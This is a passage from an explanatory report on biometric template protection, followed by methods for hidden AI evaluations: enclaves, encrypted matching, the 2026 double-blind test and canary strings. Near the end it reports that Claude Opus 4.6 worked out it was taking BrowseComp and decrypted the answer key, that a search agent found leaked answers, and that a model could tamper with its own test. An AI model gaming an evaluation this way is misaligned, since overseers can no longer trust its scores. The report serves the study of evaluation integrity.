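The customer's two embeddings are 27 degrees apart, so about 85 percent of their bits would agree in a longer code. A stranger's embedding, (1, −2, 2), is 64 degrees from her template. If he had her secret, he would match about 65 percent of her bits instead of 50, and someone who sounded more like her would match more. In one fingerprint version with 180 bits, the equal error rate rose from 0 to 5.31 percent when impostors had the right secret.

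Rathgeb and Uhl think testers should always assume the secret has been stolen, because a system that could rely on it staying secret wouldn't need the biometric. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* reports a similar effect with PolyProtect, the face protection scheme. Recognition was better with protection than without it at almost every setting, probably because each person had a separate key. The paper predicts that accuracy will fall when an impostor has the right key.

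A stolen secret also helps the thief estimate the template. If he has the directions and the bits, he knows whether each total was positive or negative. In the example, this confines the template to one eighth of the possible directions. The middle of that region is (1, 1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real template. For an embedding with hundreds of numbers, the estimate is rougher, but its similarity would still be about 0.8 if the bank stored as many bits as the embedding has numbers.

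Issuing a new secret may not solve the problem. *On the Risk of Cancelable Biometrics* (2019) argues that an attacker who can closely imitate a person's projected template in one system may be able to do so in another, because a further projection can convert the first template into the second. Its analysis of BioHashing leaves out the step that rounds the projected values to bits, so it is weaker evidence about the complete scheme.

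Later schemes were designed to stay secure even if the secret was stolen. Two of them used index-of-max hashing, which compares several random projections and stores only which one was largest. Their designers claimed that both schemes resisted reversal, false acceptance and linking even with the secret stolen. *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing* (2019) found both severely vulnerable to false acceptance and linking in that case.

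### When an approximate answer is enough

PolyProtect tries to keep the template safe even from a thief who has the key. It takes five consecutive numbers from a face embedding, v₁ to v₅, and replaces them with one:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

The key consists of the coefficients c, whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents e, the numbers 1 to 5 in random order. The software then does the same with the next five numbers. Successive groups can overlap by up to four numbers, which preserves more information and improves accuracy.

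With no overlap, an embedding of 512 numbers becomes a template of 103 numbers. A thief with the key therefore has 103 equations in 512 unknowns. These have infinitely many solutions, so in theory nobody can work out the original embedding. But an embedding close to the original will also pass.

Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues measured how often software could find an embedding close enough to impersonate the person in an unprotected system set to a false match rate of 0.1 percent. They also measured how often the protected system rejected genuine users at the same false match rate. "Selected" keys are random keys that survived a trial attack.

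| Faces and network | Overlap | Templates reversed: random keys | Selected keys | Genuine users refused: random keys | Selected keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studio photographs, iResNet100 | 0 | 85.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| Studio photographs, iResNet100 | 3 | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Infrared video in a car, EdgeFace | 0 | 78.3% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 20.3% |
| Infrared video in a car, EdgeFace | 3 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.5% |

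Across the experiments, the attack reversed between 68.5 and 100 percent of templates with random keys, but at most 4.4 percent with selected keys. Selected keys made recognition less accurate, especially without overlap. An overlap of three gave the best compromise. With an overlap of four, the software couldn't find a suitable key for everyone.

Selecting keys also takes time. With the studio photographs, iResNet100 and an overlap of three, the software rejected an average of 442 keys per person and took half an hour to find a good one. At that rate, one machine would take almost six years to enroll 100,000 people. The single-key version of PolyProtect avoids this delay. The operator can even choose the key before enrolling anyone, because Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues found that keys selected using random numbers in the right range also worked on real faces.

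### Fuzzy commitment

Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg proposed fuzzy commitment in 1999, a way to use a hash with a biometric trait that varies between readings. The bank picks a random key, combines it with the customer's biometric data, and stores the combination along with a hash of the key. A later sample that is close enough to the first recovers the key, and the bank checks it against the hash.

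This requires an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair errors. The simplest one repeats each bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority in each group of three. Suppose the customer's voice gives the bits 101100, and the bank picks the key 10. The code turns the key into 111000. The bank compares this with the voice bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, an operation called XOR. It stores the result, called the offset, along with a hash of the coded key, and discards everything else.

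| Step | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Voice at enrollment | 101 100 |
| Coded key | 111 000 |
| Stored offset | 010 100 |
| Voice on a later call | 101 110 |
| Later voice XOR offset | 111 010 |
| After the majority vote | 111 000 |

On the later call, one voice bit has changed, so the same bit is wrong in the recovered key. The majority vote corrects it, the hash matches, and the customer gets in. If two bits in the same group had changed, the vote would have produced the wrong key and the bank would have refused her.

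If all combinations of voice bits are equally likely, the offset reveals nothing about the key, because any key could have produced it. But it narrows down the voice bits. The first group of the offset, 010, could come only from 101 or 010, so a thief has to consider two possibilities instead of eight.

Some patterns of biometric bits are more common than others. If 101 is much more common than 010, the thief can guess the first bit of the key. A well-known iris scheme used 2,048 bits from each eye to protect a key of 140 bits. In a test on 70 people, it refused fewer than 1 in 200 genuine attempts and accepted no impostors. But Rathgeb and Uhl cite an estimate that the key had only 44 bits of entropy. Trying all 2^44 possibilities at a billion guesses a second takes about five hours.

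They also cite successful attacks that exploited the structure of the error-correcting codes in iris schemes. Designers usually have to divide a template into chunks to protect a long key, and some chunks may contain little entropy. A thief can then attack those chunks separately instead of guessing the whole key at once.

Biometric data are also often too noisy for the code to correct. According to Rathgeb and Uhl, two scans of the same iris typically differ in 20 to 30 percent of their bits. If each bit changes independently with a probability of 25 percent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong 16 percent of the time, and a 128-bit key would be recovered correctly less than once in a billion attempts. Better codes correct more errors, but their added redundancy leaves less room for the key. *WiFaKey* (2024), which applies fuzzy commitment to faces photographed in uncontrolled conditions,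 calls this mismatch between noise and error correction the "noise gap".

An attacker can also link two commitments from one person without the key. Suppose a medical helpline enrolls the same customer from the voice bits 101110 and picks the key 01, which the code turns into 000111. The helpline stores the offset 101001. XORing the bank's offset with the helpline's gives 111101.

This result combines the difference between the recordings with the difference between the coded keys. With the repetition code, and with most others in use, the XOR of two coded keys is another valid coded key. If one person made both recordings, they differ in few bits, so the result is close to a valid coded key. Here it is one bit away from 111111. Offsets from two different people give a more random result, and with this code about three quarters of the groups in it would contain an error. Six bits are too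 few to show whether the offsets came from the same person, but several hundred could be convincing. One published defense is to shuffle the biometric bits differently in each database.

### The fuzzy vault

Fuzzy commitment needs the bits in a fixed order, which doesn't suit fingerprints. A fingerprint scan gives a set of points where ridges end or split, and a second scan may miss some and add others. Juels and Madhu Sudan designed the fuzzy vault for such sets in 2002.

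A fuzzy vault hides a key in the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose the key is (3, 2), which gives the line y = 3x + 2, and the fingerprint features are the numbers 1, 4 and 6. The system stores the points (1, 5), (4, 14) and (6, 20), which lie on the line, among many random "chaff" points that don't. A new scan that finds any two of the real features picks out two points on the line, which are enough to recover the key. Real vaults use higher-degree polynomials and correct errors.

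The vault's security depends on the chaff looking like real data. In one fingerprint design, the software added chaff points one at a time, and the later ones tended to have less empty space around them, which helped researchers tell chaff from real features. A thief with two vaults made from the same finger can also compare them to find the real features, since only those appear in both. The chaff is the only thing hiding the real features, so a thief who finds them has the fingerprint data.

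### Secure sketches and fuzzy extractors

*Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008; first presented in 2004) defines precisely what such schemes should achieve and calculates how much security they lose. It measures a template's secrecy in bits of min-entropy. A template has m bits if a thief's best single guess is right with probability 2^−m.

A secure sketch is a piece of public data, s, made from the enrollment bits w. It must meet two conditions:

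- Anyone with s and a sample that differs from w in at most t bits can recover w exactly.
- Someone with only s can guess w with probability at most 2^−m̃, where m̃ is the entropy that remains.

The offset in fuzzy commitment is a secure sketch. After correcting the errors, the bank can XOR the coded key with the offset to get the original voice bits.

A fuzzy extractor produces a key R and a public helper string P from a biometric sample. Anyone with P and a sample close to the original must be able to reproduce R exactly, but to someone who has only P, R must look perfectly random to within a small deviation ε. A bank would store P and a hash of R, so a thief would have to guess a random key instead of a voice.

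If an error-correcting code turns k bits into n, the sketch costs at most n − k bits of entropy. In the voice example, n is 6 and k is 2. Six random bits have 64 possible values, and the offset narrows them to 4, so the loss is exactly 4 bits. Turning what remains into a key costs a little more. The guaranteed length of the key is

ℓ = m − (n − k) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2

This formula gives discouraging results for real systems. A standard BCH code, a widely used type of error-correcting code, with n = 511 and k = 76 corrects up to 85 errors, or about one bit in six. That is less than the typical difference between two iris scans. The sketch can reduce the template's entropy by 511 − 76 = 435 bits. Dodis and colleagues suggest that ε = 2^−80 is small enough in practice, which removes another 158 bits. A 128-bit key would therefore require a template with 128 + 435 + 158 = 721 bits of entropy, but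 this template is only 511 bits long.

Even a perfectly random template would have only 76 bits left after the sketch, too few to guarantee any key at that ε. Real templates are much less random. If the 511 bits contained 250 bits of entropy, a generous figure for most traits, the sketch alone could remove all of it. The theorem would then guarantee nothing, though this doesn't prove that a thief could recover the template. The template is safe only if nobody finds a way to use what the sketch reveals.

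A better code would help somewhat, but Dodis and colleagues show that the code-based sketch is already close to the best possible for random data. A bank could instead tolerate fewer errors, but it would then refuse more genuine customers. It could also combine several traits. Rathgeb and Uhl describe a fuzzy vault combining fingerprint and iris that refused 1.8 percent of genuine users, compared with 21.2 percent for the fingerprint alone and 12 percent for the iris alone. The system has to combine the traits before protecting them because, as Rathgeb and colleagues point out, separate templates would let a thief attack each one alone, much as two short passwords are easier to guess than one long one.

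### One trait in several databases

Dodis and colleagues deliberately left out the case where one person enrolls several times and a thief gets all the helper strings. Xavier Boyen was the first to show that this could break secure sketches and fuzzy extractors.

For example, if the voice bits are 101100, the bank's offset reveals which bits are equal within the first three and within the last three, leaving four possibilities. Suppose another company uses the same voice bits but groups the first, second and fourth together, and the third, fifth and sixth. Its offset also leaves four possibilities, but together the offsets leave only two. In practice the result is less exact, because two recordings rarely give identical bits. Still, shuffling the bits makes records harder to link but can reveal more once a thief knows that the records belong to one person.

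Reusable fuzzy extractors are designed for repeated enrollment. *Robust and Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-entropy Rate Randomness Sources* (2024) defines reusability through a game in which an attacker gets the results of many enrollments based on related samples, then tries to tell a key he hasn't seen from a random string. The extractor is reusable if he can do barely better than guessing. A robust extractor also detects changes to the helper string, which matters if an intruder can alter the database. These guarantees apply only to data with the statistical properties the proof assumes, so a bank would need evidence that its customers' voices have them.

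Any fuzzy extractor stops being safe once someone has the biometric trait itself. *Biometrics-Based Authenticated Key Exchange with Multi-Factor Fuzzy Extractor* (2024) makes this point and adds a password to the extractor as a second factor. For a voice, a clear recording may be enough to give someone the trait.

### Fuzzy extractors for neural embeddings

Most fuzzy extractors expect bit strings in which noise flips a few bits, but neural embeddings are lists of decimal numbers, and noise shifts many of them slightly. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) found only two earlier designs that handle this kind of noise and have practical settings, and nobody had carefully examined the security of either.

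In the assumed attack, a thief has copied everything the server stores permanently, as in a password breach, and can also query the protection system. The thief uses a public collection of other people's faces to train a neural network that reconstructs faces from protected data. This succeeded more than 60 percent of the time against the earlier schemes, because their public helper data leaked information about each embedding. The leak occurs because the embeddings of real faces aren't uniformly random.

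In 2023, Rathgeb and colleagues found no published attack that used deep learning directly against a protection scheme, but they expected such attacks soon. Prabhakar's team confirmed that prediction within about two years. A scheme tested only against older attack methods may therefore be weaker than its results suggest.

Prabhakar and colleagues also propose a replacement, Snapper-FE. They prove it secure against any attack strategy, provided that real embeddings are as unpredictable as they assume. It also resisted the attacks they tried. They worked with faces and left audio for future research.

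### Learned protection

In a learned scheme, the network that recognizes a person also protects the template. Rathgeb and colleagues describe networks that take a key as a second input. The key might switch on a random part of the network or rearrange its internal values, so the same face with a different key produces a different template. Training rewards the network for producing similar templates when the person and the key are both the same.

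Another approach is to train a network to give exactly the same code for every sample from one person. An ordinary hash can then protect the code as it would a password. *BioDeepHash* (2024) does this, and XORs the code with a string chosen for each application before hashing it. If the stored hash leaks, the operator changes the string and issues a new hash. The paper tested the scheme's linkability on a collection of iris images, using Gomez-Barrero's measure, and concluded that the scheme was unlinkable.

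A stable code solves the noise problem, but false matches still limit security. A thief with the hash, the string and the network can try other people's irises until one gives the same code.

*SlerpFace* (2024), a newer scheme for neural templates, moves a face template part of the way toward random noise and discards some of its features. Its linkability score, D_sys, was 0.05, compared with 0.94 without protection. PolyProtect scored about 0.2 in Krivokuća Hahn's experiments, but those used different data. The evidence that SlerpFace is irreversible is weaker, because it comes partly from an attack that its own designers built. PolyProtect's first evaluation, which was misleading, also relied on an attack by the scheme's designers.

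A related approach trains a network to put less sensitive information in its embeddings. Prabhakar and colleagues cite attacks on this approach that re-identified at least 30 percent of users when the protected network was still at least 80 percent accurate. They see such training as a supplement to cryptographic protection, not a replacement for it. Rathgeb and colleagues called the early results of learned protection promising but wanted a rigorous search for weaknesses.

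### Protection for voices

Most learned schemes protect faces, so a bank looking for evidence on voice has to rely more on schemes that apply a hand-designed transformation to neural voice features. *ChaRVoC* (Vo-Hoang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines a voice, a memorized PIN and a random number that the caller reads aloud. Speech recognition software checks the number, which makes it harder to get in with an old recording.

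To protect the template, the system rounds each voice feature to a whole number and writes it in Gray code, a binary code in which consecutive numbers differ by one bit. In ordinary binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so a tiny change in the voice could flip all three bits. In Gray code they are 010 and 110. The system XORs the encoded features with a hash of the PIN and stores the result. When the customer calls again, the system uses her PIN to remove the hash and compares the recovered bits with her new recording.

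The researchers compared ChaRVoC with three other cancelable schemes. The table gives equal error rates.

| Scheme | VoxCeleb1 (celebrity interviews) | TIMIT (read speech) | VOiCES (noisy rooms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-take-all hashing | 9.34% | 8.62% | 18.04% |
| Index-of-max hashing | 8.26% | 7.26% | 15.30% |
| Ranking-of-element hashing | 3.21% | 2.29% | 11.88% |
| ChaRVoC | 2.88% | 1.70% | 11.37% |

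ChaRVoC was the most accurate on all three collections and much faster than the others. But its equal error rates make it look more practical for a bank than it would be, because at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it rejected 25 percent of genuine speakers on VoxCeleb1 and 52 percent on VOiCES. The paper gives no error rates for the same voices without protection, so it isn't clear how many of these rejections the protection caused.

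Vo-Hoang and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that nobody can reverse the template. The proof relies on the information lost in rounding. For example, 3.6 and 3.9 both become 4, so someone who sees the 4 can't tell which it was. But as with PolyProtect, a thief doesn't need the exact number. With the PIN, he can remove the hash and read every feature to within half a rounding step. The secrecy of the voice features therefore depends mainly on the PIN, and the paper reports no test with a stolen PIN and no attempt to reconstruct a voice.

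The linking test has a similar gap. Templates of one voice with different PINs looked no more alike than templates of different people, as intended. But many people reuse PINs. If a customer used the same PIN at two companies that both used ChaRVoC, the XOR of her two templates would cancel the hashes and leave only the small difference between her recordings. Anyone with both databases could then link her records without knowing the PIN. Mixing a different salt into the hash at each company would prevent this, but the published formula doesn't include one.

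## Can the check be run without anyone seeing the reference?

An ordinary check exposes the reference while it runs, because the bank decrypts the template or the tester sends the questions to the developer's server. Three techniques can avoid this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Multi-party computation splits the data among several computers so that none can read it alone. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that the operator should be unable to see into.

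### Matching encrypted voices

Homomorphic encryption uses two keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt numbers and calculate with them in encrypted form, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt the result. Given encrypted versions of 3 and 4, a server can produce an encrypted 7 or an encrypted 12 without learning any of these numbers.

In *Privacy-preserving Similarity Calculation of Speaker Features Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Rahulamathavan (2022) built a speaker verification system this way. The customer's phone creates both keys and keeps the secret one. At enrollment, it sends the server her encrypted embedding and the public key. When she logs in, the phone encrypts a new embedding, the server computes an encrypted similarity score, and the phone decrypts the score and checks it against the threshold.

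The encryption scheme can only add and multiply, but cosine similarity also requires dividing by the lengths of the two embeddings. The server therefore approximates the division. To estimate 1/√a, it starts from a guess x and improves it:

new x = 1.5x − 0.5ax³

For the template (2, 1, 2) and the new embedding (2, 2, 1), the products add up to 8, and a is the product of the squared lengths, 9 × 9 = 81. The correct value of 1/√a is 0.111. If the guess is 0.1, one step improves it to 0.1095, which gives a score of 0.876 instead of the exact score of 0.889. A second step gives 0.889, but each step adds multiplications, which slow the calculation.

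The fastest version used one step and took just under 1.3 seconds per check with a high-end laptop as the server, which is quick enough for a phone call. The equal error rate rose from about 7.8 to 10.6 percent, mostly because the encrypted numbers were less precise. A more precise version raised it by only 2.2 points, but took about seven seconds. Storage is a bigger problem, because each customer's public key is 110 megabytes in the fast version. A bank with a million customers would need 110 terabytes for the keys alone. The test used 151 speakers and an older kind of embedding, so the error rates may not apply to current systems.

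This design protects the template from the bank, but the bank has to trust the phone. Because the phone checks whether the score is high enough, a thief with a modified app could report a match whatever the score. Rahulamathavan considers a thief who steals the phone and tries other people's voices, but not one who alters the app. The thief would also see every decrypted score, which the score-based attacks on voice systems need. *Homomorphic Encryption for Speaker Recognition* (2018) lists protecting the score as a requirement for this reason.

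*IDFace*, the face search scheme, gives the secret key to a separate server instead. One server stores the encrypted templates and computes the encrypted scores. The key server decrypts the scores and reports only the best match, if its score is above the threshold. Anyone who controls both servers can read every template, and the first server sees each new face unencrypted.

Searching a million encrypted faces took 126 milliseconds, compared with 63 without encryption. One earlier method would have needed more than three days. Much of the improvement came from rounding every number in a template to −1, 0 or 1, so that the server can add instead of multiplying. On one standard collection, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of genuine pairs recognized fell from 98.4 to 97.8 percent. Systems compare voice embeddings by angle, as they do face templates, so a similar speedup may be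 possible for voices.

### Splitting a template between companies

Suppose the bank hides the template (2, 1, 2) by storing (502, −299, 102), as in the phone example, but this time another company holds the rest, (−500, 300, −100). The two lists add up to the template. When the customer calls and her new embedding is (2, 2, 1), each company multiplies its list by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The bank gets 1,004 − 598 + 102 = 508, and the other company gets −1,000 + 600 − 100 = −500. The two results add up to 8, the same as with the real template.

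Here both companies see the new embedding. A full system splits it as well, so the companies have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two split numbers, and these messages are the main overhead.

World ID, an identity service that tries to ensure that each person signs up only once, uses multi-party computation to compare irises. A device called an orb photographs a new user's eye and turns the image into a 12,800-bit code, with a mask that marks unreliable bits. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) explains that the system rotates the new code into 31 slightly different positions and compares each with every code in the database. Checking one new user against a million enrolled codes therefore takes 31 million comparisons, which cover about 400 billion pairs of bits. The yes-or-no result still reveals whether the person had enrolled before.

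According to *BioBind* (2026), the published protocol assumes that most of the parties are honest and that all of them follow the rules. If there are three parties, any two could combine their pieces and read the irises. A party that breaks the rules could also produce a wrong answer, and signing it wouldn't help because a signature proves only who sent the answer. *BioBind* analyzes the published design and doesn't audit the live service.

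Splitting the data has a clear advantage over encrypting it because there is no secret key to steal. *IDFace* includes a two-server version in which a thief has to copy both databases to learn anything. The servers exchange 15 to 81 megabytes for each search of a million faces, compared with 8 to 13 for the faster encrypted version.

### Enclaves

An enclave calculates on unencrypted numbers, but its hardware encrypts everything it writes to memory, so someone who copies the memory from outside should get only encrypted data. The chip creates a new memory key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

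This is useful only if the people sending data know what software is running inside the enclave, which they can learn through remote attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognize a genuine chip's signature. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, and the chip signs a report containing the hashes. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that before sending anything, a user should check that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the report includes a random number the user just supplied, which rules out a replayed old report, and that the hashes match the expected software.

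A hash alone doesn't reveal what the software does, so someone has to build the same software from its public source code and get an identical hash. If every check passes, the cloud company could read the data only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer or by exploiting a flaw in the hardware or software. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds that users can reject versions with known flaws, since the hashes identify the version.

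Enclaves are also much faster than multi-party computation for testing AI models. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for running private tests on private models. The tester can trust the developer with the questions, the developer can trust the tester with the model, or both can trust a third party. If they don't trust anyone that much, they can use an enclave or multi-party computation. The researchers timed the third-party, enclave and multi-party computation options on public models and tests.

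| Model | Third party, time per sample | Enclave, time per sample | Multi-party computation, time per sample | Data exchanged in multi-party computation, whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.33 s | 3.2 TB |
| BERT-Base (text) | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata (Hindi text) | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s | 12.2 s | 75.7 TB |
| Llama 2 7B (text) | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.3 s | 199 TB |

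At these speeds, testing Llama 2 on all 5,153 samples would take less than five minutes in an enclave and more than 17 hours with multi-party computation. Multi-party computation would also send about 39 gigabytes over the network for each sample. The text samples were only 100 tokens long, but a current model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Multi-party computation also requires everyone to know the model's architecture, which leading developers usually keep secret. Rajore and colleagues call its costs "tractable", which is fair for small models but doubtful for the largest ones.

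### The double-blind evaluation of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind and four other organizations announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's commercial models in an enclave. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and Google wasn't supposed to see the test.

Two organizations evaluated the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The enclave ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip.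 PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the work.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the test code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can shut the enclave down but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for the signed hash of its software.
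4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model and the test to practice with.
5. Each side uploads its real material and code, and can hide parts of the code from the other.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed on beforehand.

The hardest part is that Google's code could copy AVERI's prompts out of the enclave, but Google doesn't want AVERI to read all of it. Even secret code mostly consists of calls to standard functions, such as adding two lists of numbers. The proposed solution is for software to check that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out, so that AVERI can approve the code without reading those parts.

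AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses, and had its staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Afterward, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method works in practice but not how safe the model is. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said it took no payment for the work, though its policy allows it to accept free use of models from developers, including Google DeepMind.

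The technical report's figure for the slowdown, under 5 percent, comes from Nvidia's 2023 tests of its own chip. The team didn't publish a measurement from the evaluation. Independent measurements from the TRUCE platform give the figure some support, since the enclave slowed Llama 2 by about 1 percent, although it slowed the much smaller BERT by 18 percent. Trask and colleagues regard legal agreements and code review as the main burden.

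Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is small enough to fit on one chip. The largest models need many chips with encrypted connections between them, a setup the team has not yet tried. The team also speculates that an enclave could stop a model that tampers with its own test, because the software's hash would no longer match. That would be valuable given the ExploitGym break-in. But the report describes hashing the software as it loads, so catching later changes would require more checks during the test.

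### Google's double role

An enclave is meant to protect users from the company that runs the computer. In this evaluation, AVERI was testing that same company's model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report is more cautious and lists three weaknesses.

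AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's private functions ran in the enclave without going through the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. The source code is public, though, and an outside party validates the build process. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge "places Google in the verification path" and increases the trust placed in it.

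AVERI relied on Google to confirm what was running on Google's machine, and some of it was Google code that AVERI couldn't read. The enclave still protects well against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log that someone later uses for training, and it would stop an ordinary employee from looking at the prompts. It is much weaker evidence that Google couldn't have read them if it had tried. Nothing suggests that Google did try, but half of the report's thirty authors are affiliated with Google, so an independent review of the setup would be useful.

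Researchers have published physical attacks on enclaves, and Intel and AMD have generally replied that their products aren't designed to stop attackers with physical access to the hardware. Google has that access in its own data centers.

An earlier trial divided the roles better but had nothing secret to protect. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried the method on Microsoft's cloud, with Microsoft and Nvidia checking the attestation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. Everyone could read the model's code. With all the participants on a call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the computation.

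A future evaluation could combine the two by testing a secret model on another company's cloud, with attestation that the developer doesn't control. The developer would then have to entrust its weights to an enclave in someone else's data center. The code that AVERI couldn't inspect would still be a problem on another cloud, although an enclave without network access would make it less of a threat.

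### Checking the quality of a hidden test

A developer may reasonably worry that a test it can't read is a bad one. Rajore and colleagues suggest letting an independent auditor inspect a random sample of the questions. If at least 5 percent of the questions are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 contains no faulty ones is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. A much smaller sample is enough when errors are more common. If 42 percent of the questions had errors, as in FrontierMath before its revision, a sample of ten would contain no faulty ones only about 0.4 percent of the time. However, the auditor has to be able to recognize an error, and sees every question in the sample.

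A dishonest tester could show the auditor a good test and then run a different one. To prevent this, the tester first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the questions, like the hash that registers a model fingerprint. An enclave can check that the questions it receives match the commitment. Without an enclave, the tester would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

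### What repeated results give away

All of these methods hide the inputs to a calculation, but somebody has to receive the result. When a server computes a similarity score from encrypted data, the score reveals as much about a voice template as if the data were unencrypted. The same problem affects hidden tests.

Suppose a test has 200 true-or-false questions in a fixed order, and the developer learns the total score after each run. The developer could submit a model that always answers "true", then one that answers "false" to the first question and "true" to the rest. If the score rises by one, the answer to the first question is "false". By repeating this for each of the other questions, the developer learns the whole answer key in 201 runs, and can then build a model that gets every question right without reading any of them. The tester can stop this by shuffling the questions before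 each run.

Shuffling doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions and reporting the best. Trask and colleagues cite a study of a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, then published the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta. Suppose 27 equally good versions would each average 40 percent on a 200-question test, and their mistakes are independent. The best would score about 47 percent by luck. Real versions of one model share many mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller. The tester can remove this gain by retesting the chosen version on unused questions.

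Limiting the number of runs helps too. In PySyft, both sides have to approve each computation, so an evaluator can refuse to run the test again. The evaluator can also report only a rounded score or a pass. But a developer needs details to make its model safer. If AVERI tells Google that a model gives dangerous answers about one kind of cyberattack, Google can fix the problem, but Google also learns what the hidden prompts ask about and could train the model to refuse only those requests.

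## Can a test be published without giving away its answers?

Outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes or run it on another model. Many test makers therefore publish their questions and protect only the answers, or publish both in a form that software collecting training data should skip.

### Markers and published keys

The weakest protection is a marker string, or canary string. The test maker puts a long random code in every file of the test, and developers discard any document that contains it. The best-known code came with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many later test makers put BIG-bench's code inside their own, so a developer who filters for BIG-bench's code also catches those later tests.

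A marker string keeps a published test out of training data only if developers filter for it and every copy of the test still has it. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with that model, Anthropic removed documents that contained marker strings, included five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, or shared more than 40 percent of their 20-token sequences with a test. Some test material still got through. On one problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's working led to 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic then found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data.

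Several models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, can reproduce the BIG-bench code. The code must have been in their training data, but it also appears in blog posts about testing, so this doesn't prove that the test answers were there too. Google searches its data for the test questions and ignores the code. The forum post calls this weaker than filtering for the code, while a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini calls it stronger, because it also catches copies without the code. A developer could do both, which the commenter would prefer.

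*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) proposes encrypting the test, for example in a password-protected zip file, and publishing the password next to it. Software that collects web pages automatically won't normally enter a password, but a researcher can open the file in seconds. Compression without a password isn't enough, because some of that software unpacks files. The paper also recommends a license that forbids people to repost the test unencrypted. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) includes a marker or encryption among its 46 good practices for test makers.

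Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers want clean test data as much as testers do, and they leave dishonest developers to other researchers. They didn't have to consider models that browse the web on their own. BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of web research, has 1,266 questions with encrypted answers and a publicly available key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that on two of the questions, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Nobody had told it not to do this, and it tried the same thing on 16 other questions but failed for technical reasons.

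Anthropic later flagged 11 unintended solutions in a run where several copies of the model worked together. When it blocked the leaks and repeated those questions, the model still got eight of them right, so its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. If the test had been about weapons, the decrypted answers would have mattered much more than the score.

An agent may not need the decryption key if someone has reposted the answers in plain text. *Glasseek* (2026) records a search agent that found BrowseComp answers on Hugging Face this way. A license can forbid reposting, but the test maker still has to find the copy and get it removed.

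*QuArch* (2025), a test of reasoning about computer architecture, combines several barriers. Users must accept conditions before they get the files, and the testing software decrypts the solutions only in memory. The makers also keep some questions unreleased, and a developer who wants to appear in the public ranking must submit the model for testing on those questions.

### Publishing hashes of the answers

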